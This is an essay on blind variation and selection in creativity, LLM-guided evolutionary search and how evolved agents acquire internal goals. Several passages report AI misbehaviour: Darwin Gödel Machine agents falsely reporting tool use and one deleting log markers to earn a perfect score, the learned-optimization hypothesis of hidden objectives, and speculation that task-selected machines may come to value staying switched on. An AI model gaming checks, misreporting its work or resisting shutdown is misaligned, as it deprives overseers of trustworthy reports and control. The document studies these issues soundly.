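They argue first that some of the guidance is an illusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a swindler who tells half of a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, 32 will receive five correct predictions in a row, and they may well think he can see the future. A scientist's successful idea can look inspired for the same reason, if she has forgotten the ideas that failed or was never conscious of them.

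Stein and Lipton concede that random guessing alone cannot explain discovery, since it would be wild to suppose that Kepler reached his laws that way. They therefore turn to heuristics, rules that restrict which guesses a person makes. For example, a chemist puzzled by one compound looks at how similar compounds behave. Stein and Lipton compare this rule to a half-formed wing, which could not have lifted an animal into the air but may have helped it trap insects. Likewise, the rule was useful for earlier problems and now makes a harder one manageable. They think that some heuristics are innate but that people acquired most of them through earlier blind variation.

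This preserves Campbell's thesis as a historical account, but the chemist's present guesses are still directed, because she is now more likely to think of an explanation that works than of one that doesn't. The claim about machines would fail if the changes had been biased towards useful ones from the start, but on Campbell's account that bias had to be acquired. If an experimenter gives a machine good heuristics at the start, the machine doesn't have to acquire them, so its success is no evidence that blind trials could have produced those heuristics.

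### How sighted is a guess?

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has developed Campbell's theory since the 1980s, tried to measure how far a guess is informed. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the person comes up with it at the outset is p, its eventual usefulness is u, and the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness is v. The idea's "sightedness" is

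s = puv.

A mathematician who needs the roots of a quadratic equation thinks of the standard formula at once (p = 1), it works (u = 1), and she knew that it would (v = 1), so s is 1. Now suppose that an idea has an even chance of occurring to someone (p = 0.5) and works perfectly (u = 1), but the person had only a hunch that it would (v = 0.5). Then s is 0.25.

Without v, the formula could not distinguish knowledge from luck. Simonton imagines someone who habitually calls heads and happens to be betting on a coin loaded towards heads. Her calls are likely and useful, but she doesn't know about the coin, so v is 0, which makes s 0 too.

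The formula gives an odd result for bad ideas that experts never consider. No modern chemist would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning released. Here p and u are about 0 and v is about 1, so s is also about 0, as it is for a wild guess, even though expertise keeps the idea out. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, avoids this problem by measuring blindness by 1 − v alone.

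He defines an idea's creativity as

c = (1 − p)u(1 − v),

so that a creative idea must be original, useful and surprising to the person who has it. The quadratic formula scores 0 and the hunch scores 0.25. It follows that a highly creative idea cannot be highly sighted, but this is built into the definitions, since one formula rises with p and v and the other falls with them. A critic who denies that a creative idea has to surprise its creator can reject the conclusion along with the definition.

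Simonton therefore adds predictions that could prove false. If creative people can't tell in advance which ideas will work, they should produce many useless ones, and their attempts should not steadily improve. He accepts that the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

His best-known test used Picasso's 45 dated sketches for *Guernica*. He separated them into 79 figures and asked judges to arrange these by apparent progress towards the finished painting. The judges largely agreed, but their order did not match the dates. One sketch that Picasso abandoned shows a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder.

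Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, questions what this shows. If Picasso turned from one part of the painting to another, the sequence could look like backtracking even though each part was progressing. An artist who deliberately compares several good alternatives would also leave discarded sketches behind, so their number is weak evidence that Picasso was working blind.

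### Do ideas have ancestors?

In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, Gabora (2011) also makes the more basic objection that creative thought does not meet the conditions under which selection explains anything. Dark moths become more common on dark trees because birds eat the pale ones. Selection explains this change in the population because the moths vary more or less at random and pass on what they inherited.

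Ideas have no such lines of descent. Any idea can combine with any other, so thoughts about cars may contribute to stop signs, toy trucks and songs about toy trucks, and nobody can say which of these are variants of which. Changes acquired by an idea are also passed on. A child does not inherit its mother's tattoo, but someone who rewords a friend's idea and repeats it passes on the new wording. Organisms in one generation face roughly the same conditions, whereas each of Picasso's sketches changed his view of what the painting needed, and so how he judged the next sketch. Gabora concludes that creative minds generate a few possibilities intelligently instead of many blindly.

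Simonton had replied to an earlier version of the argument about changing tests by arguing that a new sketch doesn't remove the old ones, so an artist can accumulate alternatives and then choose among them all. Gabora answers with the example of a designer who is stuck on a new kind of chair, goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next morning he sees a different idea in the same drawing, because he realises that a large enough beanbag could hold a whole body.

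By 2022, Simonton had dropped the label "Darwinian" and considered it a mistake to have used it. The philosopher Alexander Bain had described invention as trial and error in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, and Campbell's 1960 article did not cite Darwin. The theory was never about heredity, so it does not require ideas to have ancestors. Gabora had anticipated this move and thought that, without Darwin, all that remains of the theory is the claim that people generate ideas and then choose among them, which is also part of other theories of creativity.

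Ashby's homeostat selects among wirings that have no descendants, so the absence of heredity does not rule out selection. Gabora's point about bias is stronger. If knowledge biases the guesses, both the bias and the later selection contribute to the result, and one has to find out how much each contributes. This is nearly impossible with an artist, but with a machine one can remove the knowledge or the selection and run the search again.

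### Programs that a language model rewrites

When a language model supplies the variation, an evolutionary algorithm still scores and selects candidates as usual. The computer sends the model a stored program, a description of the task, an instruction to improve the program, and often the scores of earlier attempts. The model then writes a change, such as a new version of a few lines. It chooses each piece of text partly by chance, using probabilities it learned in training, so the same request can produce many different changes. The computer tests the changed program and stores it only if it runs without crashing and scores well enough.

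Gabora's questions about ancestry have clear answers here, because the computer records each new program's parent and the fitness function usually stays the same throughout.

Suppose the program controls the bath's gas tap and contains the line

tap = "closed" if temp < 37 else "open"

which is the wrong way round. The line has 39 characters, and a computer can replace each with any of 94 other printable characters, so there are 3,666 possible one-character changes. Only one of them, turning < into >, corrects the fault. Most of the others stop the program from running at all. (Evolutionary algorithms for programs usually swap whole expressions for this reason.) A language model that has read a great deal of code is likely to notice that the heating goes off when the water is cold. If it made the right change half the time, its knowledge would be worth almost eleven bits by Dembski and Marks's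 measure, which compares the chances of success with and without help.

This variation counts as directed under Merlin's test, because the model is more likely to turn < into > in a program where that helps than in one where it does harm. The variation also breaks Campbell's third rule, because each proposal is an attempt to correct the previous program.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI compared random mutation with mutation by a language model that had learned from programmers' changes to real code. They took a short program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones, put between one and five bugs into it, and counted how often a single mutation repaired it completely. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, reaching zero at five, while the language model's fell much more gradually.

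Random mutation's success falls exponentially because the chances of making each repair multiply, as Ashby described. A model that recognises several bugs can correct them all in one edit. But the comparison put random mutation at a disadvantage by allowing only one step. With more steps and a score that rewarded each repair separately, cumulative selection could have removed the bugs one at a time.

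Lehman and colleagues then used the model to evolve Python programs that build walking creatures from masses and springs, in a simulated world new to the model. The process produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. They also trained the model further on changes that had survived selection, so the results of one search improved the model's guesses in the next. This process is close to Campbell's hierarchy, and its intermediate steps were recorded.

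Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same cycle to open problems in mathematics and to Google's own software. One of its programs multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Its developers also tested the system without retention by asking the language model to improve the same original program every time. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. At least on those problems, selection was still necessary despite the model's knowledge, because its best proposals depended on improvements kept from earlier rounds.

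In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a programming agent rewrite its own code, including its tools for editing files and its way of checking its work, while the underlying language model stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software faults that the best agent could repair rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The system kept an archive of earlier agents and could build new ones from any of them. The system did worse when it could build only on the latest version, and also when the agent that proposed the changes could not itself improve.

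These experiments show that retention matters even when the guesses are good. They don't show how much the language model's knowledge contributes, because none of them replaced the model with random edits. The 2022 comparison did, but only for repairing one small program.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions two more recent systems that carry the method further. One is AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests its own code. The other is a much larger search, announced by OpenAI in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and built on each other's promising results. According to OpenAI, the agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

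The way a language model acquires its knowledge is hard to reconcile with Campbell's thesis. Gradient descent calculates each correction from the model's error, rather than trying changes blindly and keeping the good ones. This looks like the kind of counterexample that Cziko invited. A defender of Campbell can reply that the training text records centuries of human trial and error, and that the mathematicians who developed gradient descent had made many false starts. Both points may be true, but the second could be used to defend the thesis against any invented method. It is safer to say that blind trials are one source of the knowledge that guides later search, and that a machine can also acquire such knowledge by calculation.

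### Selection, learning and search compared

Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao built a mathematical model of how much faster directed change can be. Its world has two kinds of year, which we can call wet and dry. Each individual prepares for one or the other. Those that prepare for the right one all leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none. A lineage in which everyone prepares for wet years dies out in the first dry one, so it pays to be divided. If wet years occur with probability w, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share w of its members prepare for them. With any other share f, its average logarithmic growth per generation falls short by

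R = w ln(w/f) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − f)).

In the main example, the climate changes permanently and w rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with f = 0.6, and the rest have f = 0.4. R is then 0.081, so the adapted lineage outgrows the rest by about 8 per cent per generation.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which this population could adapt. In the Darwinian version, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the adapted one gradually takes over. In the Lamarckian version, members of the other lineage also learn and pass on what they learned, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation. Their f rises from 0.4 to 0.42, then to 0.438. In the agent-directed version, members of that lineage search before they learn. They produce one or more variants of their behaviour, each closing a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the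 best.

| Version | Average generations until the loss of growth falls to 1% |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Lo and Zhao leave mutation out of the Darwinian version, so these numbers don't compare blind with informed variation. The 145 generations are the time a rare type needs to spread once it exists, not the time blind search would take to find it. If no individual had f = 0.6 at the start, Darwinian adaptation would never happen.

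In the agent-directed version, by contrast, every variant moves in the right direction, and only the distance is uncertain. With a single variant, the evaluator has nothing to reject, so the whole drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from the assumption that the agent guesses the right direction, which the model does not test. If a variant were equally likely to move the same distance the wrong way, producing one and keeping it would leave the average gap unchanged.

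With these numbers, learning must also close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation to guarantee a faster long-run rate than selection alone. At 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one. As the slow learners improve, the adapted lineage loses its advantage over them, so selection replaces them more slowly while they are still far from the best behaviour.

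### When the target is wrong

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator and the learning process target the wrong value. The searching lineage approaches this value just as fast as it would the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. More variants only bring it to the wrong value sooner. The adapted lineage stays at the true optimum. Reproduction still depends on the environment, so this lineage eventually takes over and the population recovers.

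The recovery can be very slow. Suppose the target is 0.55 when it should be 0.6. Once the searching lineage has settled there, R is only 0.005, and the adapted lineage takes about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If the target is badly wrong, say 0.9, R is 0.31 and this takes about 30 generations. A small error lasts longer because the fitness difference between the two lineages is smaller.

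The final loss is the same in both cases. Almost the whole population eventually descends from the one individual in 10,000 that was right from the start, so it is about a ten-thousandth of the size it would have reached if everyone had been right. In the case of the near miss, this loss takes many more generations to build up.

The recovery requires two of the model's assumptions to hold, that reproduction continues to depend on real outcomes and that some lineage has kept the right behaviour without following the evaluator. If every lineage searches towards the wrong target, selection has no better one to favour. Mutation could produce a better lineage, but the model excludes mutation. Natural selection therefore corrects the error here by favouring a useful variant that the population had retained, rather than a new one produced by blind variation.

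The evaluator is a vicarious selector, and it can fail as taste does with saccharin. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents sometimes produced false reports of having used a tool, and Zhang and colleagues scored them on whether they stopped doing so. The score relied on markers in the agents' logs, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the problem. The score did not penalise this change, so further selection by the same score would have favoured it. But the archive still held earlier agents with the markers intact, and selection could have restarted from those with a better test.

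## How selected machines come to pursue goals of their own

Lo and Zhao wrote the evaluator into their model, and the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine specified how its agents were scored. But animals have evaluators that nobody wrote, such as pain and taste. If selection could produce one in a machine, the machine could judge results itself and change its behaviour accordingly, instead of depending on an outside process to discard its failures.

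Braitenberg's vehicles have no part that evaluates their state. Wiring that steers a vehicle away from the edge keeps it on the table, but if someone swaps the wires to its two motors, it drives off. A homeostat has relays that make it try other wirings when something goes wrong. A relay is about the simplest evaluator possible, since it only divides states into acceptable and unacceptable. Ashby installed the relays and decided when they should close, so the homeostat is no evidence that selection can produce them.

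### How ultrastability could evolve

Ashby argued briefly in *Design for a Brain* that natural selection could build an ultrastable system in small steps. He starts with an organism whose reactions are all fixed. Suppose a mutation gives it a single step-function, which jumps to another value when the organism is in distress but before any essential variable reaches a fatal level. Any resulting change in how the organism reacts to its surroundings might save its life. This slight advantage could be enough for the mutation to spread through the species. Later mutations could add more step-functions, each improving the chance of survival a little.

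To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the surroundings change, any one set of reactions has a one in ten chance of suiting the new conditions, and the organism lives long enough to try every set it has. With fixed reactions, its chance of survival is 10 per cent. One step-function with two values gives it two sets of reactions and raises the chance to 19 per cent. Two step-functions raise it to 34 per cent, three to 57 per cent and four to 81 per cent. If the surroundings stay favourable, the step-functions never change value and do no harm.

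Ashby did not test this. His first mutation must produce a step-function (a quantity that jumps), make it jump at the right level of distress, and connect it to behaviour. A step-function that jumps too early disrupts reactions that were working, and one that jumps too late is useless. But if the process did work, selection would set the limits at which the jump happens as well as produce the mechanism, because organisms with badly placed limits would die early. Selection would then have fixed a goal, as the third version of the claim requires, in a system that does much more than a rock settling in a bowl.

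What such a system achieves in the world depends on its sensors as well as its limits. In one of Ashby's examples, an ultrastable system keeps an internal reading between 0 and 10, and a sensor sets the reading to 5a − 20, where a is some outside quantity. The reading stays within its limits only while a is between 4 and 6, so the system holds a close to 5. If the sensor's rule changes to 5a + 5, the system holds a close to 0, even though its limits are the same. Ashby also imagines a mobile machine that seeks light through a coloured filter, so that it seeks red places if the filter is red and green places if it is green. A mutation in a sensor could therefore change an organism's goal without changing its evaluator.

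### Trial and error inside the head

A step-function jumps only after something has begun to go wrong. It would be safer to reject a bad action before performing it. Dennett's 1975 essay *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, collected in *Brainstorms* (1981), describes how this ability could evolve. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that have had good results and abandon those that have had bad ones. Dennett thought that behaviourist psychologists had failed to explain all learning this way. But he agreed with them that an explanation of intelligence must not presuppose intelligence, and selection meets that condition.

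Dennett's account begins with animals that have fixed wiring. Some mutants have wiring that can change, but this helps them only if they keep the changes that turn out well. Selection can solve this problem by giving them reinforcers, internal events that make the behaviour just before them more likely to recur. In some mutants the wrong events act as reinforcers, so that injury, for example, encourages the behaviour that caused it. In a lucky few, the effects of food and water act as reinforcers, and their descendants inherit a capacity to learn. Dennett called these animals Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

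A Skinnerian creature has to perform an action to find out whether it is a mistake. In the next step, some mutants have what Dennett called an inner environment, a part of the brain that responds to a possible action before the body performs it and makes the action more or less likely. Some inner environments would be useless or harmful, but a good one would help an animal learn faster and more safely. In Campbell's terms, the inner environment is a vicarious selector. Dennett added that it need not be entirely innate, because an animal could also learn better ways of testing its ideas.

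An inner environment is a mechanism, so it can sort possible actions only by their physical features in the brain. Dennett saw that such sorting is useful only if a pattern of brain activity usually leads to the same kind of behaviour. If the pattern that made an animal jump yesterday makes it crouch today, rejecting that pattern will not prevent jumps.

Dennett also argued that all genuine learning must involve generating candidates and testing them. A system that learns acquires a new design. If all the information in that design comes from outside, somebody else has redesigned the system. If it was all inside from the start, the system is only carrying out its old design. In the remaining cases, the old design leaves something open, and an arbitrary event inside or outside the system fills the gap. The result will be better than chance only if the old design can reject bad contributions.

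Classical conditioning does not seem to fit the pattern of variation and selection. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains that in this kind of learning an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell because food had regularly followed it, not because they had tried several responses and kept the one that worked. Ashby had earlier drawn the same distinction by asking whether the animal's behaviour affects what happens next. He cites an experiment in which Culler and colleagues sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg. The dog soon struggled whenever it heard the tone. When they gave the shock only if the dog did not raise its foot, the struggling narrowed to a precise lift of the leg.

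Dennett could reply that the bells and meals are the arbitrary contribution, and that the dog's brain keeps some of the connections between them and rejects others. His argument allows the contribution to come from outside. But "generate and test" then covers almost any use of experience and no longer implies that the animal tries anything that could fail.

The two kinds of learning may also have evolved in a different order from the one Dennett's account suggests. Godfrey-Smith draws on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, by which time researchers had found classical conditioning in nearly all the major groups of animals with a left and a right side, even in a worm with only 302 neurons. They had found learning from reward in fewer groups, such as bees and crabs, and only in groups where they had also found classical conditioning. Taken at face value, this suggests that prediction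 came first and that learning from reward evolved several times. Godfrey-Smith warns that the gaps may only mean that nobody has run the right experiment. Some specialists also doubt the distinction, since an animal that repeats a rewarded action may have learned that the experience of performing it predicts food.

### Learning that makes evolution easier

In his account, Dennett assumes that each new evaluator would bring a net benefit, but he does not address whether learning also affects what can evolve later. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with twenty possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 ways of making or omitting them was of any use. A network with nineteen correct decisions was no more useful than one with none, so selection could not build on partial successes.

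Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. One form made the connection, one omitted it, and one left it undecided by providing a switch. An organism set all its switches at random, tested the resulting network, and set them again if the network was wrong. If it found the right network, it kept those settings. Its offspring inherited its genes but not the settings, so their switches started out undecided.

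The population had a thousand organisms, and each could make up to a thousand trials. At the start, on average, half the genes were undecided, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. An organism with n trials left when it succeeded had a fitness of 1 + 19n/1000, so faster learners had more offspring. An organism with a wrong gene could never succeed, so its fitness was always 1. The table gives the expected results for organisms with no wrong genes.

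| Undecided genes | Chance of success per trial | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | certain | 100% | 20 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually as more genes are correct, instead of jumping only when all of them are. An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones does much better than one with five correct and fifteen undecided, although neither was born with the right network. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. It is like scoring single letters in Dawkins's program instead of only complete lines.

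The simulated population reached the target with far fewer organisms than there were possible networks, but it never did so without learning. About three organisms in a starting population have no wrong genes, and there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them learns the right network. If all the genes were fixed at random, a population of a thousand would contain the right network only about one time in a thousand. Even then, the organism's offspring would usually lack the network, because recombination would break up the set of genes. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that an organism with the right network would leave, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring without learning, but more than one with learning.

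Not all the right decisions became innate. As the table shows, replacing the last five undecided genes with correct ones raises fitness by only 3 per cent, so there is little selection pressure to replace them. Learning can prepare the way for inherited abilities, a process called the Baldwin effect after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

Learning reduces the number of organisms needed, but not the number of trials. One generation in which no organism succeeds uses a million trials, nearly as many as there are possible networks. Learning is therefore an advantage only if a trial is much quicker than producing a new organism. Hinton and Nowlan reasonably assume that it is, since an animal can try many movements in the time it takes to raise one offspring. They also accept that the effect matters little if evolution can already reach the solution through gradual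 improvements.

The organism stops searching when it finds the right network, so it must be able to recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan built this ability into their simulation, and they point out in a footnote that it has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. This is the most important detail for the origin of goals. They add that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to achieve.

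### Rewards that evolved

David Ackley and Michael Littman let the ability to recognise success evolve as well. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), they simulated agents on a 100-by-100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Agents gained energy by eating, reproduced if they stored enough of it, and died if they starved or suffered too much damage. An agent's success depended only on how long it lived and how many offspring it left, because the simulation had no fitness function.

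Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves, and the evaluation network turned what the agent could see into a single number. At each step, the agent compared this number with the previous one. If the number had risen, a learning procedure made the last move more likely in similar situations, and if it had fallen, less likely. Learning changed the action network throughout the agent's life, while the evaluation network stayed as it was at birth. Mutation and recombination altered both networks between generations.

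Ackley and Littman wrote the learning procedure but did not program the agents to treat plants as good or carnivores as bad. Agents whose evaluation rose near carnivores learned to approach them and were likely to die, while those whose evaluation rose near plants learned to find food and left more offspring.

Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longer than those that could only learn, which in turn did better than those that could only evolve. Ackley and Littman suggested that a useful goal is easier to specify than useful behaviour. A single connection can make the sight of a plant raise the evaluation, but the action network must produce a suitable move for each direction in which a plant may lie.

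They continued one successful population far beyond the usual time limit and compared how fast different genes changed. Genes that matter for survival change slowly, because selection removes most of their mutations. At first, the genes for evaluating food changed slowly. Later, the genes for acting on food changed slowly, while the evaluation genes changed more freely. Early agents had learned to approach plants because they valued them, and their descendants approached plants from birth. This is the Baldwin effect again, but here selection had produced the goal that guided the learning.

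Ackley and Littman had supplied the learning procedure. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020), however, Anselmo Pontes and colleagues tested whether learning itself could evolve. They used Avida, the platform on which Lenski and colleagues had evolved logic functions. They started with programs that neither moved nor learned and let populations evolve in four environments. Each program had to follow a trail of nutrients with cues that indicated the direction of the next step. The computer tested each program on a randomly chosen trail before the program reproduced.

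When a cue's meaning stayed the same over many generations, selection favoured reflexes, such as always turning left at that cue. When the meaning differed from one lifetime to the next but stayed constant for part of each, inherited reflexes were unreliable, and some populations evolved to learn the meaning from experience. The reflexes had to evolve first because learning used them as parts, and many successful programs never learned.

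The programs that learned also evolved what Pontes and colleagues called an intrinsic value system, which treated some results as confirming a response and others as evidence against it. The experimenters had provided the instructions, the cues and the benefit of staying on the trail, but had not written a reward signal for the programs to learn from or a procedure for using one. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that undirected variation and selection can produce an evaluator inside a machine, at least in environments where its evaluations soon affect the machine's success.

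### When the internal goal and the selection criterion differ

In Ackley and Littman's world, selection favoured agents that left more offspring, but an offspring count would have come too late to help an agent decide where to move. Each agent's evaluation network instead had to use something available at every step, such as nearby plants. Selection could favour a network that rated the sight of plants highly as long as seeing them correlated with survival. If someone added poisonous plants to the grid, agents would go on learning to approach them, because an agent's evaluation network could not change during its lifetime.

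In the long run, once agents inherited good behaviour directly, a bad evaluation no longer did them much harm. An agent that heads for food from birth can survive and reproduce before learning undoes its inherited habits, even if its evaluation falls as it nears food. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because the good action network protects the bad evaluation network from selection. Mutations can then accumulate in the evaluation network until the agent's internal goal conflicts with the behaviour that keeps it alive.

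In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training a neural network by its results could also produce a network that searches through possible actions for those that score well on an objective of its own. Its trainers check only how it performs in training, so an objective that led to the right behaviour there would pass, even if it differed from theirs and led to different behaviour elsewhere.

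In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a case that outwardly fits the hypothesis that selected machines can come to pursue goals of their own. They trained an agent in a video game to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned something other than "reach the coin", but its behaviour does not show whether it searched for actions that met an internal objective or had only acquired a habit of running right.

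Gradient training is not undirected variation, because it favours changes that reduce the error. The argument of Hubinger and colleagues still applies, since it depends on judging a system by its results in a limited set of situations. Shielding, however, would have a different effect. If an internal evaluation stops affecting a network's results, gradient descent neither corrects it nor fills it with random errors, so it would tend to stay as it was, whereas in Ackley and Littman's agents it decayed.

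### Do machines need to struggle for survival?

If selection can produce internal goals, it may matter what the selection was for. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no values of their own because they never had to keep themselves alive. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Natural selection has given it many mechanisms for telling them apart. A language model does not produce its own parts. Data centre staff keep it running, and it would do nothing to restore the power after a failure.

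People also select language models for usefulness, and the models learn from human writing and feedback. Heylighen concludes that the models have acquired preferences but not inherent values, and that their goals come from their users. He sees no reason to expect them to seek power or try to survive, because those drives evolved in organisms that competed for resources.

Ackley and Littman's results fit the first part of this argument fairly well. Their agents had to find energy or die, and they evolved evaluations connected with food. On a strict reading of the argument, the agents should still have no inherent values, because the computer maintained their networks and they never rebuilt any part of themselves. An internal evaluator can therefore evolve in agents that don't rebuild themselves, even if Heylighen is right that a richer kind of value depends on rebuilding.

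The Avida experiment is harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Pontes and colleagues chose to count following a trail as success, much as developers choose to count a useful answer. The programs did not compete for control of their power supply, yet some evolved internal tests of whether a response had worked. Selection for a task that someone else chose can therefore produce an evaluator. The chosen task probably affects what the evaluator favours, and a machine that people select for pleasing them may well come to favour pleasing them. Heylighen treats reinforcement learning as a faster form of trial and error, so he cannot rule out such evaluators by arguing that training is not selection.

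A drive also doesn't have to come from a struggle for survival. Agents in the 1991 experiment came to value the sight of plants because it helped them survive. In the same way, a machine selected for finishing long tasks might come to value whatever helps it finish them, including staying switched on. Heylighen replies that no agent could work through all the steps by which power or survival might serve its goal. He compares the problem to chess, which has too many possible games for any machine to examine them all. He thinks language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in light of human writing, and that these steps incorporate human values. But chess programs find strong moves without an exhaustive search, and a machine could likewise find a few effective ways to stay switched on. Neither evolution experiment tested this, so they don't rule it out or show that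 it is likely.

### Goals that an agent chooses for itself

A goal might also depend on what a particular agent has already learned. Hamidi and Deacon point out that in the usual account of machine learning, an engineer provides the reward. Theories of animal motivation instead derive it from the need to keep quantities such as temperature within limits, and attribute those limits to evolution. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent could generate its own objectives using a rule that refers to the agent's own state.

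His main example uses prediction error. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's present value by a factor γ of 0.9. If the goal is three steps away and the agent moves directly towards it, its true value V is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent has its own estimate of this value, V̂, which may be wrong. After each step t, it can calculate a prediction error

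δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ,

where Rₜ is the reward it has just received and the other two terms are its new and old estimates. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected. If one adds up all the expected future errors, multiplying those t steps away by γᵗ, every estimate except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving

U = V − V̂.

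Gershman's agent picks the goal for which U is greatest.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, before the agent has learned the way | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Exit, after it has learned the way | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| A place it knows it can't reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A place it overrates | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.17 |

The agent pursues goals that it can achieve but has underrated, and stops pursuing them once it has mastered them. An agent that only maximised V would keep going back to the nearest exit. Gershman compares the first agent's behaviour to that of children in an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz. Children who had to fetch stickers from a box walked straight to it, but when the experimenters invited them to play, most followed a spiral path marked on the floor.

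This makes the agent's choice of goal depend on its own history, so two agents in the same maze may pursue different things. But Gershman chose the rule that favours pleasant surprises, just as Lehman and Stanley chose to reward novelty, and he also specified what could count as a goal. Ackley and Littman's agents are better evidence for the third version of the claim because selection, not the experimenters, determined what raised their evaluations. Their learning procedure resembles Gershman's in that it responded to changes in the evaluation from one step to the next, but nobody has shown that blind variation would produce the rest of his rule.

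The rule also requires the agent to compare its estimate with the true value, which it does not have. In practice, it would have to predict the error in its estimate, and a bad prediction could keep it pursuing an impossible goal. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and its performance with large numbers of goals still needs testing.

An agent that sets its own rewards might also try to make everything rewarding. Gershman's rule discourages this, because the agent would soon come to expect the rewards and its prediction errors would fall to zero. He expects a harsher check on animals, because one that enjoys falling off cliffs will soon die. Ackley and Littman's agents faced the same check, since those that learned to approach carnivores were killed. But selection acted on the agents' evaluations in this way only while those evaluations still affected their behaviour.

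## Is the behaviour really goal-directed?

Ackley and Littman's agents learned to approach plants because selection had made the sight of plants raise a number inside them. Some people would call this a goal, while others would object that nothing in the simulation wanted anything. Even people who agree that a machine meets the behavioural definition used so far may disagree about whether that is enough to make its behaviour goal-directed.

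Philosophers and scientists give four main answers. Some think the mechanism is enough to make the behaviour goal-directed. Others say it depends on why the mechanism exists, on whether describing the system as having goals helps predict what it does, or on whether the system keeps itself in existence.

### Holding a state against disturbance

Ashby held that an adaptive system is a stable one. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, remarks that one person may see such a system as blindly obeying its nature, while another sees great skill in the way it returns to equilibrium. Both are describing the same movements, which is the best argument for the behavioural answer. Once an engineer has explained how a thermostat returns a bath to 37°C and what would make it fail, calling this the thermostat's goal doesn't help us predict anything new.

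The philosopher Ernest Nagel worked out this answer in the 1960s and 1970s. He looked for two marks of a goal-directed system. The first, which he called plasticity, is that the system can reach the end state by different routes or from different starting points. The second, persistence, is that changes inside the system compensate when something pushes it off course. In one of his examples, the kidneys remove more water when the blood has too much, and the muscles release some into the blood when it has too little.

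A rock at the bottom of a bowl also seems to have both marks, so Nagel added a condition. The quantities that compensate for each other must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow them to occur in any combination. A pendulum fails this condition. If its mass is m and it hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity, so the angle fixes the force. The bath meets the condition because the water can be hot with the gas tap open or shut, which can be checked by unhooking the lever and turning the tap by hand. The tap follows the temperature only because the lever connects them.

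The thermostat and the homeostat meet this condition and the pendulum does not, which is the result most people want. But the result depends on what one treats as fixed. A potter could have given the bowl a different slope at any height, so if the bowl's shape may vary, height and slope are independent too. The condition excludes the rock only if one has already decided that the bowl is not part of the mechanism.

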